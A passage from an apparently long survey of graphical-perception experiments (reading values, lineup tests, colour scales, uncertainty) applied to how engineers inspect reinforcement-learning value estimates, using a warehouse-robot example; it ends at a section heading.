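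Even so, these results suggest that small glyphs make close Q-values hard to compare. If a Q-Glyph's spike grows from nothing at a Q-value of 0 to 30 pixels at 100, a difference of 5 is only 1.5 pixels. That is slightly below the lenient threshold for bars on a shared baseline, and far below the threshold for bars without one. The comparison is rough, because the bars in the experiment were 200 to 300 pixels long and people may notice smaller changes in short marks. In a large bar chart with five pixels per point, 52 and 50 differ by ten pixels, and most people would see which is higher.

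The second experiment also compared groups of six with groups of ten, which raised the threshold from 26 to 38 pixels. With dots, people were right 76% of the time when the group of ten had the higher average, but 56% when the group of six did. Bars showed the same effect. Yuan and colleagues infer that people looking at bars compare the total area each group covers instead of averaging the bars. They call this a perceptual proxy, an easier visual cue that people use in place of the quantity they want.

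This could easily mislead an engineer who compares two wings of the warehouse using a bar of $V$ for each crossing. Ten bars with a value of 45 cover more of the screen than six with a value of 55, so the worse wing may look better. Drawing the average as a separate mark would prevent this mistake, although an average also leaves out some information.

McColeman and colleagues tested memory, which people need when they look at one state and then another. Their 49 students saw two, four or eight values for three quarters of a second. After a quarter-second blank screen, they redrew the values with the mouse in a different part of the screen. Each student saw three of the six kinds of chart. The table gives the resulting ranking of the charts by the size of the error in a single answer.

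| Values shown | Charts from smallest to largest error |
|---|---|
| 2 | Tilted lines, bars, misaligned bars, lightness, bubbles, line chart |
| 4 | Bars, tilted lines, misaligned bars, lightness, bubbles, line chart |
| 8 | Bars, misaligned bars, lightness, bubbles, tilted lines, line chart |

Tilted lines drop from first place to fifth, and line charts come last throughout, even though they use position, the best channel in the classic ranking. Other measures give yet another order. Bubbles, for example, produced the most consistent answers for four and eight values, but those answers were consistently inaccurate.

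This ranking should not replace the old one. With four values, the estimated probability that a chart would beat the next one in the list was at most 56%, close to chance. The method of answering may also have favoured some charts, since dragging the mouse upwards is a natural way to draw a bar but an odd way to turn a line. The number of values mattered much more than the channel. An answer about a chart with two values had a 71% chance of being more accurate than one about a chart with eight.

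The warehouse robot has four Q-values per state and the Racetrack car has nine, so an engineer who tries to remember one Q-Glyph while looking at another is doing a task that people do badly with any visual channel. Placing the glyphs side by side shortens the interval, but the engineer still has to remember one glyph while moving their eyes to the other.

### Reading a single mark

If the ranking depends on the task, it helps to test the same people on several tasks. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, with 105 people on Mechanical Turk, seven channels and four tasks: reading a value, noticing a small difference, reading one channel while another varies, and detecting an odd mark at a glance. The charts had no axes, gridlines or labels, only marks in a square frame.

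In the reading task, participants saw one mark and typed its value as a percentage of the full range, or in degrees for tilt and curvature. Before each block they saw what the full range looked like. The score for each answer was

$$\log_2\left(|P - S| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

where $P$ is the answer and $S$ the true value, both as fractions of the range. The added eighth, adapted from Cleveland and McGill, keeps the logarithm finite when the answer is exactly right. The table converts the average scores back into percentages of the range and subtracts the eighth. Random answers would give a typical error of about 27%. The last column belongs to the detection task, where guessing would give 0.5.

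| Channel | Typical reading error | Correct answers about an odd mark after 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a point on a line | 9% | 0.889 |
| Tilt | 9% | 0.830 |
| Length | 11% | 0.803 |
| Curvature | 12% | 0.864 |
| Saturation | 15% | 0.793 |
| Area | 19% | 0.917 |
| Lightness | 21% | 0.770 |
| Hue | Not tested | 0.904 |

The clamped Racetrack scale runs from −100 to 100, so an error of 21% is 41 points. Someone reading a value of 52 from lightness alone could easily take it for 11 or 93. A legend beside the map would help, since these participants had to remember the colour scale. Lightness did worse partly because the frame gave them something to measure lengths and areas against.

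A shared baseline also helped when participants reported the difference between the positions of two points on parallel lines. The typical error was 12% if the lines started level and 16% if they didn't.

Surprisingly, tilt did as well as position, even though angle ranked poorly in the classic ranking. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the charts used in the older experiments. A larger pie slice has a wider angle but also a larger area and a longer arc, and people tend to go by the area. A single tilted line lacks these other cues, which suggests that people can read directions well when nothing else in the mark competes for their attention.

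Area did badly because people overestimated areas smaller than the maximum. Their answers followed roughly the true value raised to the power 0.424, so they would report a square with a quarter of the maximum area as about 56%. They may have been judging the side of the square instead of its area. Once Lee and colleagues allowed for this curve, the typical error fell from 19% to 9%, as low as for position. Designers could therefore rescale areas to match what people see, but the same kind of correction barely helped lightness, where the error only fell from 21% to 20%.

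### The smallest difference people notice

In the next task, participants saw two marks side by side whose values differed by up to 10% and said whether they were the same or different. Lee and colleagues recruited another 45 people for this task to get enough answers across that range. They left out position because they assumed that, for side-by-side marks, judging position is the same as judging length.

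The smallest noticeable difference changes along the scale, and they modelled it as

$$|\Delta|(x) = w_0 \frac{x}{x_{\max}} + \frac{1}{\frac{1}{w_L x} + \frac{1}{w_R (x_{\max} - x)}} + c$$

Here $x$ is the value of the reference mark, $x_{\max}$ is the top of the scale, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the answers. The first term grows in proportion to the value, as in Weber's law, the rule that people notice a fixed percentage change. The middle term falls to zero at both ends of the scale, because people can use an empty or full mark as a reference. The constant $c$ depends on how reliably people should notice the difference.

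Saturation followed Weber's law almost exactly, so people needed larger differences to notice a change as the colour became purer. The threshold for lightness stayed nearly constant from black through the greys, then fell steeply close to white. People were best at noticing changes in tilt near horizontal and vertical. At low values, length and area had the smallest thresholds and lightness and tilt had the largest, but lightness had the smallest threshold of all near the top of its range.

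If this carries over to a heatmap that runs from blue through white to red, small differences should be easiest to see near white, where values are close to zero. The near-tie at the warehouse crossing would be harder to see because its values would be medium red. The experiment used greys and a single red on uncalibrated screens, so a designer would have to test the actual colour scale. The result does show that equal numerical steps may not look equal to people.

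### Arrows that vary in direction and size

Many displays put two numbers into one mark, such as an arrow whose direction shows the action and whose size shows its value. Lee and colleagues tested such combinations by having participants read one channel, such as tilt, while another varied at random. The typical error in reading tilt was 9% when nothing else varied. It was 10% or 11% when saturation, lightness or length also varied, but none of these increases was clear. The error was 15% when curvature varied and 27% when area varied, and random answers would give an error of about 27%.

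Tilt covered a range of 180 degrees, so an error of 27% is about 49 degrees. If a robot moves in four directions, an arrow that looks more than 45 degrees off is closer to a wrong direction. Taken at face value, the result means that an arrow plot with larger arrows for higher values could leave people unsure which way the policy moves the robot.

The result may exaggerate the danger for arrows, though. The area marks in the experiment were filled squares, which look the same after a quarter turn. If participants had to judge the tilt of a square, they couldn't have told 20 degrees from 110. Someone who judged a square's tilt as precisely as a line's, but always gave the answer below 90 degrees, would have a typical error of about 24% by the same scoring, close to the experiment's 27%. An arrow's head removes this ambiguity. Some interference is still likely, because Lee and colleagues point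 to pie-chart studies in which area also overrides angle.

In the experiment, varying a line's length hardly affected how people read its tilt, and vice versa. A thin arrow that only lengthens with the value should therefore work better than one that also thickens. Another option is to keep the arrow's size fixed and show the value by colour, as the simplest Racetrack glyph does. This keeps the value from interfering with how people read the direction, but makes the value itself hard to read.

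Interference can also be one-way. The error in reading saturation rose from 15% to 22% when lightness varied, but varying saturation had little effect on readings of lightness. A map that used saturation for $V$ and lightness for the number of visits to each state would therefore make $V$ harder to read. Length was the most robust channel, with no clear loss in any combination tested. However, each participant gave only one answer per combination, so the experiment could have missed small effects.

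### Why good reading and quick detection differ

The detection task tested pop-out. Participants saw 20 marks for 100 milliseconds, too briefly to look at them one by one, and said whether one was different. Half the displays contained an odd mark, which differed from the others by half the channel's range. For example, the odd mark might have 75% of the maximum area while the others had 25%.

Area had the highest score, 0.917, although it had been one of the worst channels for reading. Length scored 0.803 and lightness 0.770. Each channel had 315 answers, three per person, so the difference between length and lightness could be chance, but the difference between area and length is too large for that.

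To read a value, a person looks at one mark for as long as necessary and judges how much of the range it fills, so a consistent distortion, such as the one for area, makes every answer wrong. In the detection task, people have no time to measure anything and rely on how strongly the odd mark contrasts with the rest. They can overestimate every square and still detect the odd one, as long as it looks different.

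Area had two further advantages in this experiment. People notice small changes in area over most of the range, so a change of half the range is a very large step. A bigger square also covers more of the screen, which changes the overall brightness at that spot, while a longer line adds only a few pixels at its ends. Lee and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of size from that of brightness.

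This suggests that an oversight display should use different visual channels for reading values and for alerting. Bars can show the Q-values at a crossing, while a large mark or a distinctive hue can flag an estimate outside the possible range. However, the display can only flag flaws that a program can detect.

The detection scores are also much higher than an overseer should expect. Participants knew which channel to watch, while an overseer may not know whether the next flaw will show up as a high value, a small gap or an odd direction. All the marks except the odd one were identical, whereas values in a real warehouse vary from crossing to crossing. Lee and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound. Experiments with heatmaps come closer to the real task, and Reda and others have challenged the whole method of ranking channels.

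### Drawing the difference itself

An overseer often compares two numbers, such as the values of the best and second-best actions, or an estimate and the return that followed. A program can subtract one from the other and draw the difference. In *Measures of the Benefit of Direct Encoding of Data Deltas*, Nothelfer and Franconeri ran three laboratory experiments, each with 13 students, to measure how much this helps.

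In the first experiment, students looked for the one pair of values that went up among pairs that went down, or the reverse. Each additional pair added 164 to 266 milliseconds to the search when the display showed the separate values, and 8 to 135 milliseconds when it showed the difference within each pair. Showing the differences reduced the added time by 49% to 95%, depending on the type of mark. Bars and dashes worked much better than tilted lines.

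In the next experiment, participants briefly saw ten pairs and judged whether more of them went up or down. Nothelfer and Franconeri report that drawing the differences improved accuracy by 30%, or by 143% when counting only accuracy above guessing. Together, these figures imply a rise from about 63% to 82% correct.

In the last experiment, students saw six pairs of values for half a second and estimated the average difference. Their errors were 25% smaller when the display showed the differences, though they tended to underestimate them. The method may have favoured this display, because students answered by adjusting the height of a single bar or dash, which looks more like a drawn difference than a pair of values.

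Here are the two best actions at the warehouse crossing, first as separate bars and then as one bar for the action gap, again with one block for every two points:

```
left         |██████████████████████████
right        |█████████████████████████

action gap   |█
```

A single bar shows the gap between two values as its length, so a viewer doesn't have to find the ends of two separate bars and judge the distance between them. Lee and colleagues found that people notice small changes best in short marks, so viewers should find it easier to tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 6 with the single bar. The bar can also have its own scale, such as 0 to 20, without stretching the chart of the Q-values.

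The advantage of showing differences should grow with the number of crossings. Searching 200 crossings would take about 33 seconds at 164 milliseconds per pair, the fastest rate for separate values, and less than two seconds at 8 milliseconds per pair, the fastest rate for differences. These figures extrapolate far beyond the ten pairs in the experiment, and finding a small gap among larger ones is a different task from finding a rise among falls, so the time saved could be much smaller.

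Plotting the difference between the observed return and the network's estimate matches the search experiment better. At the warehouse crossing, the difference is −40 − 52 = −92, which appears as a long bar pointing down. At crossings where the network is about right, the bars would be short and point either way. An overseer comparing two separate marks at every crossing would need much longer to find the one with the bad estimate.

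Showing only the differences, however, hides the original values. A gap of 2 looks the same whether the best actions are worth 52 and 50 or −60 and −62, but in the second case even the best action has a poor expected outcome. Four actions have six pairs and nine actions have 36, so a designer also has to choose which differences to draw. The action gap is a sensible choice because it adds only one number per state. Nothelfer and Franconeri recommend showing the differences together with the original values where space allows, and cite an earlier study in which viewers preferred bar charts with the differences drawn over them.

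Cutting off the bottom of the axis also makes a small gap more visible. If the axis starts at 40, the bar for left is 12 units tall and the bar for right is 10, so left appears to have a big lead. To test cut axes, Long had 122 people each do one of four tasks with pairs of bars. Cutting the axis made almost no difference for people who had to say which of two pairs had the larger gap. For those who had to say which pair had the larger percentage change, accuracy fell by 12.5 percentage points when the cut reversed the order that the bar lengths suggested, but not when the order stayed the same.

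If the chart leaves out the lowest $t$ units, two bars with values $a$ and $b$ have visible heights of $a - t$ and $b - t$, so their difference is still $a - b$ but their ratio changes. For action values, the difference matters rather than the ratio, because adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change the policy. A cut axis is therefore less objectionable here than in a chart of sales, as long as every state has the same cut. But a chart that starts at 40 can't show the values for up (30) or down (−10). A separate bar for the gap avoids this problem.

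### Predicting errors before running an experiment

Long's dissertation tries to predict how often people will misread a particular chart, for example by confusing 52 and 50, which can't be worked out from a ranking. It divides chart reading into small steps and measures the error of each. These steps include following an imaginary line from a point to an axis and finding the highest point or steepest part of a curve.

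For an experiment with 16 recruits, Long used a calibration task to estimate how far each person sat from the screen. This made it possible to express errors as visual angles, the angle a distance takes up in a person's field of view, so that results from one screen can apply to another. For the step from a point to an axis, the model is

$$\text{answer} \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta + \beta,\ \sigma), \qquad \sigma = \alpha d$$

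where $\theta$ is the true position, $\beta$ is the person's tendency to land too high or too low, and $d$ is the distance to the axis. The spread $\sigma$ grows with that distance, at a rate $\alpha$ that differs from person to person. A bar far from the axis labels is therefore harder to read precisely than one next to them.

Each step has its own error, so a model can combine these errors to predict people's answers. Long measured how well a new group of people projected points onto an axis, and used the results to predict their estimates of the average height of 60 points in a scatterplot. The predictions captured both the bias and the spread of the answers without fitting to the scatterplot data.

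In the warehouse crossing example, suppose an engineer reads each action's bar off the axis with no bias and a spread of 2 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the readings has a spread of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$ points. With a true gap of 2 points, the engineer would put the two actions in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If the chart instead shows the gap as a single bar, the engineer needs only one reading and can see which action has the higher value from the side of the baseline the bar is on.

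The prediction is accurate only if it is based on the steps people actually take. Someone who compares the tops of two neighbouring bars directly doesn't need the axis and will make mistakes less than 24% of the time. People also mix strategies. When Long asked participants to divide the area under a curve into equal halves, the best model of their answers combined an estimate of the dividing line with the position of the curve's peak, and gave more weight to whichever was more reliable. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that people use total area in place of an average.

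The steps Long measured don't include reading a colour or the direction of an arrow, so designers still have to test those steps for heatmaps and arrow plots.

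## Experiments on spotting an odd value or pattern among many

An engineer who has to check 200 warehouse crossings will look at all the value estimates in one picture, rather than compare them bar by bar, and hope that a fault stands out. The pop-out experiment by Lee and colleagues tested an easy version of this task, with one odd mark among identical ones. Real value estimates differ from crossing to crossing and shift a little every time someone retrains the network, so the engineer also has to judge whether an odd patch is a fault or an accident of training.

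### How a lineup test works

Statisticians devised the lineup test for this kind of judgement and modelled it on the police lineup. A viewer sees, for example, 20 charts of the same type and tries to pick out the one that contains a flaw. The other nineteen show data that a program sampled at random from a source without the flaw. Viewers who guess will be right 5% of the time, so a much higher score means that the flaw stands out from chance variation. Researchers can also plot the same data in two ways and measure which chart makes the flaw easier to find.

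For the warehouse robot, an engineer could train 20 networks that differ only in their random starting weights, corrupt one and draw a value map for each. If her colleagues can't pick out the corrupted network, she can't tell why from their score alone. The corruption may hardly change the map, which would make it a confuser in Kindlmann and Scheidegger's sense, or a sound network's map may look stranger than the corrupted one's.

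### Planted flaws in charts of 50 values

Correll, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Looks Good To Me*, used lineups to find out whether common charts reveal faulty data. Each chart showed 50 values. In the 19 innocent charts, all 50 came from a bell curve centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The guilty chart had one of three flaws, and each flaw came in three sizes (10, 15 or 20 values):

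- A spike gave that many values exactly the same number, somewhere in the middle half of the data.
- Outliers formed a clump far out on one side.
- A gap removed that many neighbouring values from the middle, with extra values elsewhere to keep the total at 50.

Spikes, outliers and gaps can all occur in value estimates. A spike would appear if the robot's network gave the same default estimate, say 31, to every unfamiliar crossing. The impossible estimates below −1500 in the Racetrack tool are outliers, although clamping turns them into a spike at the limit. A gap could mean that the network rates crossings as good or bad with nothing in between, or that a recording error dropped every state in some range.

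The participants saw the data as dot plots, histograms or density plots. A dot plot has one semi-transparent dot per value. A density plot is a smooth curve made by blurring each value slightly and adding up the results. The designer has to choose the opacity of the dots, the number of histogram bins and the width of the blur, and the experiment tried three levels of each. The coarsest histogram had 7 bins and the smoothest density plot had a blur of 0.07, because common rules of thumb recommend these settings for such data. Widely used plotting software applies the same rules by default.

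Correll and colleagues recruited 32 people online and analysed answers from 30, excluding two who had got every training example wrong. Each person judged 81 lineups, knew which kind of flaw to look for and took about 11 seconds per lineup. They picked the chart containing the flaw 48.6% of the time, with individual scores ranging from 11% to 85%. The table shows results by flaw and chart type. The figures for outliers and gaps come directly from the paper, and those for spikes are calculated from its overall averages.

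| Planted flaw | Counterpart in value estimates | Density plot | Dot plot | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Many states share one default estimate | 63% | 56% | 57% |
| Outliers | A group of states has extreme or impossible estimates | 64% | 42% | 40% |
| Gap | No state has an estimate in some middle range | 44% | 47% | 26% |

Density plots were clearly better than the other charts for spotting outliers, and histograms were clearly worse for spotting gaps. The remaining differences within each row could be due to chance.

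A chart's settings often mattered more than its type. In one lineup of charts, 20% of the values in the odd chart were identical. People picked out that chart 35% of the time with oversmoothed density plots and 85% of the time with plots of faint dots. With 7-bin histograms, they found gaps only 7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Doubling the number of bins to 14 raised this to 36%, but doubling it again didn't help.

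It is easy to see why wide bins hide a gap. Here are 50 invented value estimates, none of which lies between 40 and 50, first in bins of 20 points and then in bins of 10:

```
  0–20   ████
 20–40   █████████████████
 40–60   ████████████
 60–80   ██████████████
 80–100  ███

  0–10   █
 10–20   ███
 20–30   ██████
 30–40   ███████████
 40–50
 50–60   ████████████
 60–70   █████████
 70–80   █████
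 80–90   ██
 90–100  █
```

In the upper chart, the gap only makes the middle bar a little short, which could easily be chance. Histograms can also hide a spike of identical values if it falls into the bin that is already the tallest. If the chart is scaled to its tallest bar, the other bars then shrink and the overall shape hardly changes.

A wide blur, however, made outliers easier to find in density plots, because it merged the clump of outliers into a visible hump and smoothed away stray values that occur by chance. An engineer who wants to catch both spikes and outliers needs two settings or two charts.

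Real oversight is harder than this experiment in most respects. The participants knew that every lineup contained a flaw and what kind of flaw it was. They could also compare the flawed chart with 19 sound ones, while an engineer usually has one chart of one network. But the participants had no special training, and an engineer who knows what her robot's estimates normally look like might do better.

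The planted flaws were also very large, affecting at least a fifth of the data, whereas the warehouse robot's network overestimates only one crossing in 200. Its estimate for that crossing, 52, falls among the others, so none of these charts would reveal the error at any setting. A dot plot of observed return minus estimate would place the crossing far to the left, at −92, but only as a single faint dot.

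### Rainbow scales and single-hue scales

A histogram also discards the location of each state, which is the main reason engineers draw value functions as heatmaps. Researchers have argued for decades about one colour scale used in heatmaps, the rainbow, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Its critics object that these colours have no natural order, change faster in some parts of the scale than in others, and create borders where the data have none. They recommend uniform scales, such as pale to dark blue, in which equal steps in the data look about equally different. Many scientists have ignored this advice, and Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023), in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*, argue that rainbow scales have advantages in certain applications.

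Reda and Szafir (2020), in *Rainbows Revisited*, tested the advice with lineups of four heatmaps. A program generated a landscape of overlapping hills and then a second version with some hills moved or reshaped. Three heatmaps were random samples from one version and the fourth came from the other. Even samples from the same landscape looked a little different, so participants had to compare the whole pattern. The experiment had 180 participants and 12 colour scales, and guessing would pick the odd heatmap 25% of the time.

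| Type of colour scale | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Rainbow | 69.1% |
| Several hues, steadily lighter | 67.4% |
| Diverging (two hues that meet in a pale middle) | 66.2% |
| Single hue | 63.3% |

The rainbow scales ranked first and the recommended single-hue scales last, but the difference was only about six percentage points. Reda and Szafir attribute the rainbow scales' advantage to the number of colours that people can name. A rainbow divides a map into red, yellow, green and blue patches, and viewers can compare the number, size and arrangement of the patches instead of studying smooth shading. To test this, they used a large survey of colour names to estimate how many differently named colours each scale passes through, and found that scales with more names did better. However, the length of a scale's path through a standard colour space predicted the results equally well, so the advantage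 may simply come from having more distinguishable colours.

A second experiment tested whether the rainbow scale causes false alarms, as it should if it creates false borders. Half of the lineups shown to the 60 participants had no odd heatmap, and participants could answer that there was no difference. They found 68.8% of the real differences and raised a false alarm in 20.3% of the lineups without one. The rainbow scale produced more hits than the single-hue scale without measurably increasing false alarms. A blue-to-red diverging scale also produced more hits, but it led to more false alarms than viridis, a uniform scale from purple through green to yellow. The last result matters for value maps, which often use a blue-to-red scale with white at zero.

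### Large shifts and small dents

The hills in these lineups differed mostly in their overall arrangement. In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda (2022) added small details to test whether colourful scales make one kind of difference easier to spot but another harder. Each of the new lineups had six heatmaps: one in which the hills had moved (the global target), one in which a faint bean-shaped outline had changed (the local target), and four decoys. In preliminary tests with viridis, when a lineup had only one target, people found it about 58% of the time, whichever kind it was.

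In the main experiment, 68 people saw both targets at once and could click only one heatmap. They picked a target in about 69% of the trials. The table shows how often they picked the global one.

| Colour scale | Global target's share of successful picks |
|---|---|
| Rainbow (jet) | 87.2% |
| Diverging, blue to orange | 77.8% |
| Viridis | 59.6% |
| Single-hue blue | 50.2% |

With the rainbow scale, about one in eight successful picks was the local target, compared with one in two for the blue scale. The diverging scale produced nearly as strong a bias as the rainbow even though it is perceptually uniform, so perceptual uniformity does not prevent the bias.

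In a value map, a global difference might be a high-value region in the wrong part of the warehouse, if a robot has learned to pursue the wrong goal. A local difference might be a slight dip at a single crossing where something is wrong and the network has only partly learned to assign a lower value. If a rainbow colour map divides the range from −100 to 100 into six equal bands, each covers about 33 points. A dip from 52 to 45 then stays inside the band from 33 to 67, and the sharper contrasts between bands compete with it for attention.

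A study of doctors by Borkin and colleagues fits this pattern. As Reda and Szafir summarise it, doctors diagnosed heart disease from images of arteries much less accurately with a rainbow colour scale than with a diverging one. Borkin and colleagues suspected that the diverging scale made it easier to find the regions of low values on which the diagnosis depended. An engineer searching a value map for dangerous states is also looking for low values, often in small areas, so the medical result is probably a better guide for that task than the lineups of hills.

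The experiment with two targets doesn't show how well people can see local features when nothing competes with them. Someone who noticed both targets in a rainbow lineup could still report only one, and may have chosen the more obvious one. Reda acknowledges this and describes the result as a bias in attention.

In a further experiment, 70 people looked for a single target and could switch between the blue and the blue-to-orange scale. Frequent switchers, who made up half the group, found the target 63.7% of the time, while the half who rarely switched found it 38.3% of the time. Participants decided for themselves whether to switch, so switching may not have caused the difference. The frequent switchers also spent 23 seconds on each lineup instead of 16, so they may have tried harder. They were somewhat more likely to end on the scale that suited the target, but they had spent only 51% of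 their time on it. A fair test of offering both scales would assign people at random to one scale or two. Still, switching takes little effort, and the two scales seem to draw attention to different things.

### The average of a map at a glance

Sometimes an overseer only wants a general impression, such as whether the values after retraining are higher than before. People can quickly judge the average of a group of marks, an ability psychologists call ensemble perception. Mateevitsi, Papka and Reda (2024) tested this ability on heatmaps in *Science in a Blink*, showing 150 people pairs of maps for 1.5 seconds. Half the participants had to choose the map with the higher average, and the others had to choose the one with more variation.

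To be right 75% of the time, people needed a difference of 7.7% in the average and 40.1% in the variation, both as percentages of the range used in the experiment. For averages, viridis and a blue-to-red scale were slightly better than grey, and the rainbow scale was about as good. For variation, all three colourful scales were better than grey. Some participants had impaired colour vision, which may have worsened the results for the rainbow scale.

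If the average of a warehouse map could range from −100 to 100, a difference of 7.7% of that range would be about 15 points. The robot's one bad estimate raises the average by less than half a point. Even if every estimate in the warehouse were 10 points too high, many viewers would miss the change at a glance.

When participants described how they judged averages, 59% of the features they mentioned concerned the colour at the top of the scale, usually how much of it they could see. Only 20% concerned overall brightness. People apparently judge the average by the amount of "hot" colour, much as they use total area with bars. Mateevitsi and colleagues point out that a map with prominent peaks and low values elsewhere could therefore look better than it is. Overestimated states appear as such peaks on a value map, so a policy with a few badly inflated estimates may look better at first than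 a sound one.

In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles* (2018), people judged averages in coloured drawings of nerve fibres from brain scans. A rainbow colormap with constant lightness didn't make their answers less accurate on average, but it biased them upwards, however much the data varied. The paper advises against using it for averages.

### Scoring a colour scale on the actual data

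These results depend on the data as well as the colours, and most measures of a colour scale ignore the data. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, propose one that includes them. At each point $x$ of a map with values $f(x)$, they calculate

$$T(x) = \sqrt{\tilde g(f(x))} \; \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert$$

The first factor is how fast the colour scale changes around the value $f(x)$, measured in perceived colour difference. The second is how steeply the values change at that point. The average of $T$ over the whole map measures how much visible contrast the scale produces for these data.

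Suppose one scale changes by 1 unit of colour per point of value near zero but only 0.4 units near 50, while another changes by 0.6 units everywhere. On the first scale, two neighbouring crossings whose values differ by 5 points will differ by 5 units of colour if the values are near zero, but only 2 if they are near 50. On the second scale, they will differ by 3 units in either case. An engineer whose robot rates most crossings between 40 and 60 should therefore use the second scale, even if the first has more contrast overall.

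Duan and colleagues applied their measure to eight colour scales and nine datasets. On a simple ramp, which uses every value equally, its ranking of the scales closely matched that of an older measure based on the colours alone. On a field whose values bunched in a narrow range, the ranking changed considerably. Spectral, a many-coloured diverging scale that ranked second for contrast on the older measure, dropped well down the list.

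Duan and colleagues checked the measure against human judgement using two tasks from *Graphical Perception of Continuous Quantitative Maps* (Reda, Nalawade and Ansah-Koi, 2018): estimating the value at a point and judging which region was steeper. They report that the measure's ranking of the colour scales broadly agreed with people's results. More contrast should mean smaller errors, yet when the maps had finer detail, both the measured contrast and people's errors went up. The measure may therefore help an engineer choose between colour scales for one value map, but she can't use it to predict which of two maps people will read more accurately.

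It also can't detect a fault that leaves the map smooth. The robot's estimates are all about 52 along the corridor past the stairwell. The values hardly change there, so $T$ is close to zero for every colour scale.

### Do people see encodings or images?

Reda now thinks that experiments on visual channels are the wrong way to find out which displays work. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* that these experiments evaluate encodings, but viewers see only an image, which also depends on the data and on details that channel rankings ignore, such as whether dots are filled or hollow. Two heatmaps with the same colour scale can look completely different and need different reading strategies. A result from one combination of encoding, task, data and detail is therefore little guide to another, and there are far too many combinations to test.

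In an example from vision research, people quickly find a Q among many Os but take much longer to find an O among Qs. Making the letters bold makes the O much easier to find, although no theory of encodings would consider that change important.

The lineup experiments provide even more direct support. Going from 7 to 14 bins raised the detection of gaps from 7% to 36%, a larger change than any difference between the chart types' averages over all three flaws. Both charts were histograms using the same channel, so they would have tied in a channel ranking. The best setting also depended on the flaw, which a ranking would not have shown either.

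The evidence from colour scales is weaker than Reda and colleagues suggest. They call the success of the rainbow "a complete reversal of established guidelines". The rainbow did come out ahead, but only by 69% to 63%, so following the guidelines would have lost little accuracy. They also write that the blue scale gave the highest accuracy for local features, but the 2022 experiment measured which of two competing targets people reported, not how accurately they could find each one.

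The best reply to their argument comes from the same experiment. Reda had calculated a score for each colour scale by multiplying the number of distinct colour categories by the average difference between them. Jet scores 793, with six categories and an average difference of 132, while the blue scale scores 148, with two categories and an average difference of 74. People picked the global target more often with higher-scoring scales.

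To rule out other explanations, Reda tested another 70 people on three scales that all went steadily from dark to light but passed through different numbers of hues. The global target's share rose from about half to 69% and then to 79% as the score increased. The score is calculated from the colour scale alone, not the image. Across seven colour scales in two experiments, a property of the encoding therefore predicted what people would notice.

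This only partly refutes the critique. All the lineups in those experiments used the same kinds of hills and beans, so nobody knows whether the score would predict results for other features, such as the sharp edges in a racetrack's value function. The score also predicts which type of feature will attract attention, but the designer still has to know which type the flaw is. Still, the score shows that channel experiments can produce more than a list of separate results if researchers look for a reason behind the differences. Long's measurements of small reading steps are another example, because they predicted people's estimates for a new task.

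### What image-based models can predict so far

Reda and colleagues want to replace many of these experiments with computer models of human vision, and they demonstrate the approach on scatterplots. Their model passes an image through filters that respond to edges in four directions and at several sizes, roughly as the early stages of the visual system do. It then reduces the responses to about 1,000 statistics, such as averages and correlations between filters. A simple classifier uses the statistics of two scatterplots to determine which has the stronger correlation.

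The researchers trained the classifier on the true correlations and no human answers. They compared its thresholds with earlier measurements of the smallest difference between two correlations that people could detect. At six levels of correlation, from 0.3 to 0.8, the model's thresholds fell within or just outside the margin of error of the human averages. Around a correlation of 0.4, for example, the threshold was about 0.1 for both. Both detected smaller differences when the correlations were stronger.

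This is an impressive match for a model that had no human data to copy, but it covers only one task and one type of chart. Reda and colleagues say they still have to show that the method works for other charts and tasks, that it can tell good designs from bad ones, and that it makes the same unusual mistakes as people. The model has no memory or attention, so they don't expect it to replace user studies entirely. More general image-recognition networks and chatbots that read charts are not a ready substitute, because their mistakes often differ from people's.

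A heatmap of value estimates would be a natural next test. An engineer could generate thousands of maps with and without a dip at one crossing and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it failed, the dip would probably be too faint for early vision to preserve, and she could try another colour scale before recruiting anyone. Success would be less informative, because the classifier would have been trained on thousands of labelled examples, while an overseer who doesn't know that the map contains a dip could still miss it.

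## Experiments on decisions from uncertain values

An overseer who has found a suspicious value still has to decide whether to step in, and the value is only a forecast. Suppose a new loading bay opens beside one of the warehouse crossings. The robot's network estimates 50 for left, past the bay, and 48 for right. Few training runs went near the bay, so the estimate for left has a standard deviation of 30 points, while the one for right has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the probability that left is really better is

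$$P(\text{left better}) = \Phi\left(\frac{50 - 48}{\sqrt{30^2 + 2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.067) \approx 0.53$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Plain bars show left as the clear winner, but the odds are hardly better than a coin toss. If both standard deviations were 2, the bars would look exactly the same and the probability would be 76%.

Left can still be the right choice, because its estimated value is 2 points higher on average. But there is about a 5% chance that its true value is below zero, and practically no such chance for right. Left's estimate is also noisier, so it may be higher only by luck.

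### Two kinds of uncertainty

One way to measure how uncertain an estimate is would be to train several networks from different random starting weights and compare their estimates. Suppose five networks estimate the value of left at 10, 35, 50, 65 and 90, and the value of right at 46, 46, 48, 50 and 50. The averages are 50 and 48, and the standard deviations are 30 and 2. Networks trained on the same data usually agree where the data are plentiful and disagree more where they are scarce, so a wide spread suggests an unfamiliar state.

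Another way is to train one network to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. The average estimate for going left at the stairwell is 52, and such a network would assign a 76% probability to a return of 100 and 24% to a return of −100. More training data usually reduces the disagreement between networks, but it can't remove the spread of returns if the same action can lead to different returns by chance.

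A display can badly mislead people if it doesn't make clear whether it shows the spread of single runs or the uncertainty of their average. If 100 recorded runs average 52 points with a standard deviation of about 85, the standard error of the average is about 8.5, so an interval for the average is about a tenth as long as one for the next run. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared these two kinds of interval in charts of experimental results. People who saw the shorter intervals overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it than people who saw the longer ones.

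### Intervals, densities, dots and animations

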